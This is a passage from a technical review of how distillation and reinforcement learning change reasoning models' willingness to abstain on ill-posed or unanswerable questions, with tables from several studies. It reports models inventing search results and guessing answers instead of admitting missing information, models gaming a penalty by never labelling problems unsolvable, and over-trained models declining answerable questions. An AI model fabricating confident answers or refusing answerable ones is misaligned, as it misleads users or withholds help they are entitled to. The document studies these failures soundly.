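| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The general samples include writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of these samples from the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model. Human annotators checked the outputs for accuracy. Abstentions could have survived in these samples because a person can accept "I have no access to today's news" as an accurate reply, which is not possible when replies are only compared with an answer key.

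They would most likely concern unknown facts or the model's own limits. Nothing in DeepSeek's description suggests word problems with missing numbers. The general samples are also short, making up 22% of the set but only 6% of its tokens, so they have much less weight in a loss that counts every token equally than their share of the samples suggests.

### An early experiment with traces from o1

Researchers measured some side effects of trace distillation before DeepSeek released R1. In November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues reported distilling OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*. OpenAI hides o1's internal reasoning, so the group prompted the model to write out long solutions. They took problems from mathematics competitions, removed those that depended on images, required proofs or had no labelled answer, and kept those with a numerical answer.

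To see how the training affected other tasks, the researchers selected about 5,000 samples in which o1 reflected on its own work, added Chinese translations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples. The experiment used no RL. The table gives accuracy on four sets of factual questions.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10.58% | 10.41% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 47.08% | 45.76% |
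| ChineseFactEval, general questions | 69.08% | 62.65% |
| ChineseFactEval, misleading prompts | 89.70% | 92.65% |

The fine-tuned model lost little on the first two tests but 6.4 points on the third. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline largely to longer reasoning that introduced more errors. In particular, the model sometimes tried to use a search engine it did not have and invented the results. As with the invented sprint length, it made up missing information and then reasoned from it.

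On the fourth test, by contrast, the fine-tuned model gained 3 points. This test puts a wrong answer in each prompt to see whether the model will go along with it. The fine-tuned model rejected the claim in one prompt that the Pearl River is the second-longest river in China, and named the Yellow River instead. Huang and colleagues credit the gain to the self-reflection in the traces. If they are right, copying traces can make a model better at questioning claims in a prompt, which is part of handling a false premise.

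All the questions had short, verifiable answers, and the group counted only correct ones. The results therefore don't show whether the model abstained more or less often, or what happens when a premise is missing instead of false. They suggest that the choice of traces matters, because this set was selected for reflection.

### Two distilled students in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues report much larger losses in AbstentionBench, where fine-tuning for reasoning lowers abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and the instruct model it started from. These are the average abstention rates across all the datasets, with accuracy on the answerable questions.

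| Model | Abstention rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1-32B | 43% | 80% |

The abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% is an average in percentage points. Relative to their starting rates, the two models lost about 30% and 39% of their abstentions. Model size is unlikely to matter much here, since the rate among the Llama 3.1 instruct models was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

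Abstention also fell on the four mathematics and science datasets, which are closest to the reasoning models' training data. Better problem-solving does not explain this drop, because Llama 3.3 already answered over 97% of the answerable problems correctly on two of the datasets, GSM8K and UMWP, and distillation slightly lowered its accuracy on both. The distilled model still abstained much less on the versions with missing information.

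Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a reward for correctness has biased reasoning models towards definite, confident responses. But both of the models behind the 24% figure were distilled from reasoning traces, and neither received a correctness reward.

A reward could still have influenced the two students through their teacher, since both copied traces from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through two rounds of RL. The study therefore shows that a student can lose abstention without a reward of its own, but it can't separate the effect of imitation in general from the effect of imitating R1. Separating them would require a teacher without RL training, or one that abstains reliably.

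The benchmark also includes o1, which OpenAI says it trained with large-scale RL. o1 abstained on 66% of the questions that called for abstention, as often as Llama 3.3 and far more often than either distilled model. This is some evidence against the idea that a correctness reward must leave a model unable to abstain. But OpenAI has not disclosed the rest of o1's training or released its starting checkpoint, so outsiders can't tell how much abstention the RL removed or how much other training restored.

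s1.1 was trained on only 1,000 examples, and training the first version of s1 took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. s1.1 still lost more abstention than the Llama student, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. The general samples in DeepSeek's training set may have partly protected the Llama student. The two students also differ in their starting models, size and training questions, so this is only one possible explanation.

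Fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples is unlikely to have erased the ability to abstain. Muennighoff and colleagues argue that such brief fine-tuning mainly activates reasoning that the model acquired in pretraining, and it could plausibly suppress abstention just as quickly. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this when they added a system prompt telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. Abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. The group doubts that the prompt repairs the models' reasoning about uncertainty, but the result suggests that part of what the students lost was a default tendency to abstain rather than the ability to do so.

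Errors by the judge are another possible source of the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues chose a small Llama model as the judge. They also tried GPT-4o, which was hardly more accurate overall and found 77% of the abstentions, compared with 83% for Llama. However, the 300 labelled responses were answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to general questions, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models' answers to mathematics problems is unknown. It would have to be much lower there to produce a gap of 20 to 28 points.

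### Longer traces and forced answers

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long the two students could reason before answering. They capped s1.1's traces at 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. With a larger budget, accuracy on sound problems rose, but abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on GSM8K. The Llama student often finished within 512 tokens on these two datasets, so the limit made little difference there. On the harder science and mathematics questions from GPQA and MMLU, more reasoning generally made it more accurate and less likely to abstain.

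The weights are the same at every budget, so the differences between budgets arise while the model is writing. These differences fit the idea that a student has learned to keep working until it finds something to answer, because a longer trace leaves more room to try out assumptions. They fit the reward explanation equally well if R1 learned that habit through RL and passed it on.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce abstention in every model. OpenAI's interface lets users choose o1's reasoning effort. On GPQA, o1 abstained on 63% of the altered questions at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On GSM8K, it abstained on about 95% at every setting.

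The way the researchers ended the traces complicates the main comparison. In the standard test, a reasoning model had about 4,000 tokens for its trace. The researchers then inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer", and let the model continue. The instruct models replied without this prompt, and 99.8% of replies from models without reasoning training fitted within 4,000 tokens anyway.

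In one published failure, for example, s1.1 was given the question "How many bolts in total does it take?", which is all that remained of a GSM8K problem after the researchers removed its context. In its trace, the model suggested that the question might be about the Golden Gate Bridge, then considered the Channel Tunnel, then wrote that it had no idea. The trace breaks off in the middle of a sentence about the Three Gorges Dam. After the inserted words, the model answered 1,000,000 and gave the explanation that the Golden Gate Bridge has over a million bolts. If the trace had continued, the model might have asked which structure the user meant or worked through further guesses.

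Reaching the budget limit can't account for the whole drop. If it did, smaller budgets should have lowered abstention further, but on UMWP they raised it. The Llama student also lost abstention on GSM8K and UMWP, where it often finished well before the limit. The words "Final Answer" are harder to rule out as a cause, because they came before the reply at every budget and prompt the kind of response that an abstaining model should avoid. Running the instruct models with these words, or the students without them, would measure their effect. Kirichenko and colleagues did run the Llama student without them in one version of the budget test, but on some datasets it kept reasoning past the marker, which made its budget hard to control.

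### Supervised fine-tuning and RL in Tülu 3

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured abstention in the checkpoint from each stage of Tülu 3's training, at two model sizes. Each cell gives the average abstention rate, then accuracy on answerable questions.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44%, 42% | 49%, 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43%, 65% | 57%, 70% |
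| After preference training | 53%, 74% | 67%, 79% |
| After RL on verifiable answers | 51%, 75% | 66%, 79% |

After supervised fine-tuning, average abstention barely changed in the smaller model and rose by 8 points in the larger one. Abstention tended to rise in most scenarios but fell sharply when the context lacked a key detail, the scenario that includes missing premises. This drop occurred before any reward was used in training.

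Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few prompts with missing context. This is consistent with the imitation loss, which trains a student to abstain about as often as its training text does. The data did contain examples of abstention for some other scenarios. The Tülu 3 data includes the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and AbstentionBench uses questions from the same collection. This overlap probably inflates the average after fine-tuning, but it also illustrates that imitation can teach abstention when the examples include it.

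Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning used ordinary instruction data, so the drop in abstention on questions with missing context is evidence about imitation in general, not about long reasoning traces. The comparison also doesn't control for the change from a base model to one that replies to users. A base model that rambles without answering may be counted as abstaining.

The RL stage lowered the average again, by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. The distilled students lost much more, 20 and 28 points, but the treatments were far from equal. RL changed Tülu 3's accuracy by at most 1 point, whereas s1.1 gained 5 points from distillation and learned to write long traces that its starting model did not produce. A longer round of RL might have lowered Tülu 3's average much more.

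## The view that the training questions matter more than the route

After the first stage of its training, Tülu 3 abstained less often on questions with missing context, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the data for that stage had too few such questions. The third view extends this explanation to reasoning models. Nearly every problem they train on has an answer, so neither trace distillation nor RL gives them practice in abstaining. On this view, either route would teach abstention if some of the problems called for it.

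### One-sided training data

A short calculation shows why the mix of questions matters. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, work out when a model should declare a problem unsolvable. In a slightly more general form, let u be the model's probability that a question has no answer, and p its chance of being right if there is one. Abstaining earns s on an unanswerable question and costs k on an answerable one. A wrong answer earns 0. Abstaining then pays more than answering when

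u × s − (1 − u) × k > (1 − u) × p

which is the same as

u > (p + k)/(s + p + k).

Suppose the scoring rule counts an abstention as the correct response to an unanswerable question, so s is 1 and k is 0. If the model would otherwise solve a problem half the time, it should abstain when u is above one third. But if the training set contains no unanswerable questions, the true value of u is 0 for every question, and answering always scores at least as well as abstaining, however odd the wording looks. The imitation loss has the same result, because a student matches the share of abstentions in its training text, which is 0.

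It is an open question how one-sided the usual training sets are. An automatic grader needs a reference answer, so developers have good reason to pick problems that have one. *Abstain-R1* asserts that most RL for reasoning assumes solvable problems, but it does not count the unsolvable ones in any training set.

The argument is weaker when the model lacks knowledge than when the question lacks a premise. Wei and colleagues taught abstention with ordinary factual questions by changing only the reward. This was possible because a model can learn to abstain on an answerable question that it usually gets wrong. Well-posed problems, however, give a model no practice in spotting a missing premise.

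### Both routes on one small model

*Abstain-R1* reports a rare test of both routes on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For the fine-tuning stage, DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning traces and replies to about 4,600 questions, roughly half of them unanswerable, from 12 of the AbstentionBench datasets. Each reply to an unanswerable question had to abstain first, then name or request the missing information.

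The second stage was 100 steps of group-relative RL on SUM, the synthetic problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% unanswerable. One example in the paper states that cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y.

The reward has two parts. A response earns 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. The other part depends on the question:

| Question | Response | Reward |
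|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without a correct account | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Anything else | 0 |

This rule discourages abstention on answerable problems more than a plain correctness reward does, so all the incentive to abstain comes from the unanswerable ones. If the model would solve the answerable version of a problem half the time, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the problem is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. That threshold assumes the model can explain the flaw, and it rises to 83% if the model can't.

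The researchers then removed parts of the training. Their test set has about 2,900 questions from the same 12 datasets and the SUM test set.

| Training | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained and explained the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| RL only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
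| Fine-tuning, then RL | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL with no penalty for abstaining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuning on both sets of questions | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Either route alone produced most of the gain in abstention. RL alone raised abstention more, but fine-tuning was much better at teaching the model to explain what was missing, partly because the small model that judged explanations during RL was very strict. Of 174 sampled explanations of SUM problems, it accepted 61, while OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 153. A model without fine-tuning would therefore rarely have earned a reward above 0.3 for abstaining.

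The two stages used different questions, so the 13-point gap between RL only and fine-tuning only does not isolate the effect of the route. The run that fine-tuned on both sets of questions is a closer comparison. DeepSeek-V3 wrote traces for the RL problems as well, and training lasted as many steps as the RL. This model abstained on more unanswerable questions than the two-stage model, but its accuracy was 10 points lower. Removing the −1 penalty from the RL stage had a similar effect. The model's caution therefore depended at least as much on the penalty as on the route.

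The last row is the strongest support for the third view. The model trained without unanswerable questions abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable test questions, less than before any training, and had the highest accuracy in the table. It is unclear from the run's description whether the questions were missing from the fine-tuning, the RL or both. If the RL kept its −1 penalty, it also discouraged abstention more than an ordinary correctness reward would.

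The starting model also rarely abstained, and it gave the required "I don't know" twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. The experiment therefore measures how well each route teaches abstention to such a model, not how much abstention each would remove from a model that already abstained well.

The model had some ability to abstain before training. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model's abstention rate rose from 9.4% to 59.2%. The trained model's gains on benchmarks outside its training data were smaller, from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware.

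Long traces can even help when the data includes abstentions. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares fine-tuning on answers alone with fine-tuning on reasoning traces and answers, using data in which some questions require the model to decline. Abstention precision was higher with traces, by 18.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The runs with traces had 3–6% more examples, which is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. This result counts against the idea that imitating traces damages abstention regardless of their content.

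### Puzzles with no solution

Peng and colleagues varied the questions and the reward separately. They built a training set of 637 problems, 289 of them unsolvable, from four kinds of logic puzzle, mazes and competition mathematics. For example, a program made mazes unsolvable by blocking a junction that every route passes through. For the mathematics, DeepSeek's reasoning model added contradictions to sound problems. The unsolvable problems have conflicting conditions or no possible solution, unlike questions with a missing premise.

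Their method, UnsolvableRL, gives 1 for solving a solvable problem and 1 for labelling an unsolvable one "unsolvable". Wrong answers earn 0, and calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs 0.5. A model can also reply that a problem is beyond its capabilities, which earns

λ × (τ − β)

where β is the share of correct attempts in the group, τ is a target that rises towards 1 during training, and λ is a scaling factor. Declining in this way pays when the model's success rate is below the target.

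The table gives the share of solvable test problems that each model solved, then the share of unsolvable ones it detected. All the training runs shown lasted 120 steps. The Llama model is a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues report only two of the four combinations for it.

| Training problems and penalty | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Distilled Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
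| Before training | 23.0%, 41.7% | 43.4%, 38.8% | 15.9%, 34.6% |
| Solvable only, no penalty | 22.2%, 68.8% | 57.7%, 62.6% | 39.6%, 4.1% |
| Solvable only, with penalty | 26.5%, 4.2% | 65.2%, 44.4% | – |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 21.6%, 85.0% | 60.6%, 84.8% | – |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 24.2%, 74.2% | 62.6%, 81.5% | 40.1%, 46.3% |

Adding unsolvable problems raised detection in every comparison. With the penalty in place, detection rose by 70 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 37 for Qwen3-4B, while each model's accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than 3 points. Adding unsolvable problems also protected the distilled Llama, although the penalty changed at the same time in that comparison.

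The second row is harder to reconcile with the third view. Both Qwen models became much better at detecting unsolvable problems after training only on solvable ones. Qwen3-4B went from 17% to 92% on sets of numbers that cannot be combined to make 24. The models may have learned to search more thoroughly, so they could tell when they had run out of options. These runs also seem to have kept the reward for admitting that a problem is too hard, which may have made the models more willing to answer "unsolvable" as well. The runs are therefore not a test of plain RL on correctness, and they don't explain why the distilled Llama got worse.

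The third row shows that the reward matters too. The solvable problems were the same as in the second row, but the penalty cut detection from 68.8% to 4.2% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 62.6% to 44.4% in Qwen3-4B. Peng and colleagues call this "capability collapse". A model trained only on solvable problems can avoid the penalty by never using the label.

After 320 steps of the full method, Qwen3-4B solved 69.4% of the solvable problems and detected 87.5% of the unsolvable ones. Most of that success was on puzzles. On the altered competition mathematics, which is closest to the ill-posed questions in other studies, detection rose only from 14.8% to 40.4%. On sliding-tile puzzles, which were not in the training set, it rose from 0 to 15.8%.

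### A reward for stopping early

A third experiment began with a study of people. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models often continued long after noting that something was missing. The group designed a reward, called SURE, to discourage this:

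r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is 0. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and eventually abstains, its reward is about 0.63 for a 40-sentence trace and 0.92 for a 12-sentence trace. If it instead guesses after 40 sentences, its reward is about 0.13.

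They used the group-relative algorithm to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and three reasoning models with about 4 billion parameters each. About 60% of the questions were unanswerable. They came from AbstentionBench and from a version of GSM8K with one number removed from each problem.

The paper reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7% in its abstract and 17.5 percentage points in its results. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points on average, and traces became 44% shorter. A reward with a simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points.

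The most useful comparison for the third view is with a control that used acc alone as the reward. The table gives the abstention rate on unanswerable GSM8K problems, then accuracy on answerable ones.

| Model | SURE reward | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 79.2%, 72.9% | 69.1%, 75.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 61.1%, 71.8% | 71.8%, 73.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.6%, 76.2% | 72.8%, 76.8% |
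| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.0%, 70.6% | 69.8%, 78.6% |

The simpler reward matched or beat SURE on abstention in three of the four models and had higher accuracy in all four, so the extra term mainly shortened the traces. The models learned abstention from training questions for which abstaining counted as the right answer, as in the 10% mix from *The Hallucination Tax*. A correctness reward can therefore teach abstention without any change to its rule if some of the reference answers are abstentions.

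Accuracy may have fallen more than the average suggests. On GSM8K, the three smaller models' SURE checkpoints answered 92 to 95% of the answerable problems correctly partway through training, but only 72 to 76% at the end. The mix of questions could be partly responsible, since a model that abstained on everything would have been right on about 60% of the training set. The group did not train any model on the answerable questions alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much abstention such training would have removed.

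### More caution or better judgement

More abstention is of little use if the model becomes more likely to decline answerable and unanswerable questions alike. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft to test three models trained to abstain. The 300 unanswerable questions concern features that the game's wiki documented only after a cut-off date, and the models could consult only older pages. These questions therefore test whether models abstain when they lack information, not when a question is ill-posed.

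Two of the models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had learned through preference training to abstain whenever the supplied documents lack the answer. The 3B model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its starting model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy over all the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The starting model had scored 43.2% on the questions that the trained model declined, so the trained model declined many questions that its starting model could answer. On the questions it attempted, the trained model was hardly more accurate than before.

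The third model, Abstain-R1, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for abstention, abstained on the same share of unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training for abstention moves a model along the existing trade-off but not beyond it.

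That conclusion compares different models, and Abstain-R1's result looks better when compared with its own starting point. Its prompt template alone raised the untrained model's abstention rate from 35.7% to 75.7%. With the same template, training added another 12 points and reduced attempts by only 2.8 points, from 75.9% to 73.1%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the prompt, but the part from training was fairly selective. The test also put all three models in a setting they had not trained for. Abstain-R1 had never worked with retrieved documents, and the Trust-Align models had learned a stricter rule than that of the benchmark, which also accepts answers from memory.

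Fine-tuning can make models too cautious, and it can also teach them to abstain based on the wrong cues. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests models on questions about what a robot sees around it. Fine-tuned models relied on particular words in the question, such as "who" or "design", when deciding whether to abstain. They gave the same response to the same question in different scenes, even when only one scene contained the answer. Datasets that pair each unanswerable problem with a nearly identical answerable one, as SUM does, make this shortcut harder to learn.

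### Equal questions, two routes

All these experiments add questions that call for abstention and observe what a model learns. If the third view is right and only the training questions matter, trace distillation and RL on correctness should also remove equal amounts of abstention when the same starting model trains on the same answerable questions.

A fair test would start with two copies of a model that abstains on most ill-posed problems. Researchers would train one copy on a teacher's traces for a fixed set of well-posed problems, and the other on the same problems using reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. They would compare abstention at equal gains in accuracy, since otherwise one copy might abstain less because it had trained harder. The results would favour the first view if the reinforcement learning copy lost more abstention, and the second if the distilled copy did,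 especially if the teacher itself abstained reliably.

No one appears to have published this test. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has much of the right design, since it compares RL with fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning traces, using the same pool of tasks and the same starting model. With a correctness reward, RL did better than fine-tuning on every held-out task for Qwen3-4B and on 9 of 11 for a distilled Qwen model. But the tasks concern abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some evidence), and the comparison measures task performance, not abstention.

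In the nearest result on abstention, from Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, models almost stopped abstaining after either fine-tuning or RL on the same factual questions. This fits the prediction of equal harm only loosely, because the fine-tuning used no reasoning traces. Both abstention rates also ended near zero, so we can't tell which method would have done more damage if training had stopped sooner.

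The strict form of the view is hard to defend. Without changing the questions, Peng and colleagues greatly reduced detection by adding a penalty, and Wei and colleagues raised abstention by giving it a higher reward than an error. A weaker form fits the evidence better: when every training problem has an answer and every target or reward favours giving one, both routes can suppress abstention, and adding ill-posed problems with abstention as the correct response can restore much of it. This form still allows for one route doing more harm than the other.

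## Which route costs more abstention: the direct comparisons

Three studies have tested distilled and RL-trained models side by side. Fan and colleagues measured abstention on mathematics problems with missing premises. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that each model left unanswered. Yao and colleagues compared factual accuracy. All three studies used models released by other developers, so the models differ in starting checkpoint, training data and often size, as well as in training route.

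### Problems with a missing premise

The flaws in Fan and colleagues' four test sets range from obvious to subtle. The formulas with unassigned variables and the mismatched word problems are plainly faulty. In the GSM8K problems, a model has to work out that a number it needs is missing, and in the 58 MATH problems, finding the gap takes competition-level mathematics.

The table gives abstention rates on each set.

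| Model | Route | Formulas | Mismatched word problems | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No reasoning training | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trace distillation | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Trace distillation, 1,000 samples | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RL, possibly after a cold start | 0.0% | 56.3% | 10.1% | 1.9% |
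| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and RL in turn | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with RL, abstained least often on every set. General caution does not explain the instruct model's higher abstention rate on GSM8K, because each of the five models declined at most 0.5% of the original, solvable problems.

Only s1.1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so only its row shows a loss that must have come from the training. Its abstention rate on GSM8K is 28 percentage points below the instruct model's, a loss of nearly two thirds. Its rate on the mismatched word problems is 41 points lower.

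DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is 19 points below the instruct model on GSM8K abstention, but its base checkpoint had no instruct training, so it may never have abstained as often as the instruct model. Its GSM8K figure is also uncertain, because the paper's table gives 24.6% and a chart gives 33.7%. On either figure, it abstained more often than the other three reasoning models.

QwQ abstained on about 34 fewer GSM8K problems than s1.1, a larger gap than chance variation between problems would normally produce. This is the study's best sign that RL reduces abstention more than distillation does. But QwQ's starting checkpoint is unconfirmed, and if QwQ had a cold start on reasoning traces before RL, its low abstention rate reflects both kinds of training.

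The MATH column is weak evidence. Its percentages fit counts out of 52 problems, not 58, which would mean that QwQ abstained once, DeepSeek-R1 twice, R1's student three times, and s1.1 and the instruct model eight times each.

The formulas have a different weakness, because the grading instructions count a number or a formula with variables as an answer. A model that replies that ln(a + b) cannot be simplified has made nothing up, but the judge may well record its reply as an answer. This could be why the instruct model scored only 44% on the formulas and 98% on the mismatched word problems, although both kinds of flaw are easy to see. Other responses were plain guesses. When asked for the value of γ + Ξ, s1.1 answered 63, because the two letters stand for 3 and 60 in the Greek numeral system.

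Long traces may also distort the ranking. GPT-4o, the judge, is given only the last two paragraphs of each response. If a trace is cut off at a length limit, those paragraphs come from the middle of the reasoning and will seldom contain a clear abstention. Fan and colleagues also ran the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can make a long trace repeat itself. QwQ's responses averaged about 7,900 tokens on the formulas and 10,200 on MATH. But length alone can't explain its score of zero on the formulas, since the model distilled from R1 averaged 12,900 tokens there and still abstained on 42%.

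OpenAI's models show that reasoning models labeled "RL" can abstain at very different rates. On the altered GSM8K problems, o1 abstained on 55.7%, more than any other model in the study, including GPT-4o at 46.9%. The later and smaller o3-mini abstained on 23.7%. The 32-point gap between o1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from the same company, is larger than the gap between QwQ and either distilled model.

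### Factual questions left unanswered

Zeng and colleagues have a cleaner comparison for the RL step. At each of two sizes, they tested an instruct model, a student distilled from R1, and a model that another developer made by applying RL to that student. At 14 billion parameters, the third model is DeepCoder-14B-Preview, trained with RL on programming problems. At 32 billion, it is a preview version of Skywork-OR1, trained with RL on mathematics.

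The roughly 4,900 questions came from SimpleQA and FreshQA. FreshQA covers facts that change over time and includes some questions with false premises. A grader marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are the numbers of questions each model did not attempt.

| Size | Instruct model | Distilled model | RL after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
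| 32 billion | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Nearly all of the measured drop in abstention occurred during distillation, but this left RL with little to remove. At 14 billion parameters, the student abstained 1,034 fewer times than the instruct model and had only 102 abstentions left. Whichever stage came first would probably have shown most of the loss. The results show that RL did not restore abstention, but they can't show how much it would have removed from a model that still abstained often.

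The study also includes DeepSeek-V3, which left 480 questions unattempted, and DeepSeek-R1, which left 81. R1 had both fine-tuning and RL, and it started from V3's base model instead of the chat model that was tested, so this pair doesn't separate the effects of the two routes either.

#### Students that began as instruct models

Both distilled Qwen models in the table started from base models, not from the instruct models. To check whether this matters, Zeng and colleagues tested two more distilled models that did start from instruct models.

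| Student | Instruct model of the same size | Student |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-32B | 2,492 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1,107 | 78 |

They lost 98% and 93% of the abstentions. Starting from an instruct checkpoint therefore did almost nothing to prevent the loss on this test, and comparing base-model students with instruct models does not fully explain the large gaps in the first table.

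Very few of the new answers were right. In the main test, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model correctly answered 3.7% of the questions that it attempted and the instruct model did not, adding about 90 correct answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. It was right on 17.5% of the questions that both models attempted, so the instruct model had been declining harder questions. R1 did better, with 11.4% correct on the questions that V3 had left unattempted, but it still gave about eight wrong answers for every right one.

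#### A prompt that asks for a guess

In the standard prompt, the researchers asked for the model's "best guess along with a confidence score". Taken literally, this rules out abstaining, but the instruct models still left 23% and 51% of the questions unattempted. Part of the fall in abstention after distillation may therefore occur because the distilled models follow the prompt more closely.

The same Llama student lost about 30% of its starting model's abstentions on AbstentionBench, compared with 93% on SimpleQA, which suggests that the prompt or the questions made a large difference. The prompt may account for only part of the gap, because AbstentionBench mostly uses faulty questions and SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts.

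Zeng and colleagues also used a prompt that could have helped, in which they first asked for an answer without mentioning a guess, then asked the model to rate its confidence in a second round. They report confidence results for this prompt but no separate count of unattempted questions. Their counts also combine the false-premise questions in FreshQA with questions about facts the model may not know, so Zeng and colleagues give no abstention rate for ill-posed questions.

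### Stated confidence recovers, abstention does not

A model that must guess can still indicate doubt by giving a low confidence score. To measure how accurate the scores were, Zeng and colleagues used expected calibration error. They divided a model's answers into ten bins by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

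If a model's stated confidence is 80% on each of 100 answers and 30 are right, its error is 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. The table lists the error for the instruct model, the distilled model and the model with further RL, in that order. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.760, 0.342, 0.222 | 0.752, 0.240, 0.183 |
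| SimpleQA | 0.625, 0.719, 0.705 | 0.623, 0.702, 0.624 |
| FreshQA | 0.436, 0.523, 0.514 | 0.438, 0.483, 0.442 |

On competition mathematics, distillation greatly improved calibration and RL improved it further. On factual questions, distillation made calibration worse. RL reversed nearly all of that harm at 32 billion parameters but only a little at 14 billion, even though it had used only programming or mathematics problems.

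These figures cover only the questions each model attempted, which makes the instruct models look better because they skipped many questions they would have got wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the models on questions that all of them attempted. The pattern was the same, with errors of 0.598, 0.692 and 0.684 at the smaller size and 0.591, 0.640 and 0.600 at the larger.

Skywork was still badly overconfident after RL. It answered 6.8% of SimpleQA correctly with a calibration error of 0.624, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 69%. The same calculation gives about 77% for the student it started from. RL thus made the model's stated confidence somewhat more realistic without making it decline more often, as the number of unattempted questions fell from 76 to 63.

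RL after distillation therefore looks harmless or mildly helpful by one measure, and the other measure is uninformative. Some RL-trained models do decline to answer more often. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI comparison in which o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and left more of them unattempted. They suggest the weakness may come from how developers train open reasoning models.

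### Factual accuracy by training route

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Of the three studies, only theirs includes models known to have been trained with RL and not fine-tuned on traces. The table shows the average change in accuracy for each group, in percentage points.

| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Range on TriviaQA |
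|---|---|---|---|---|
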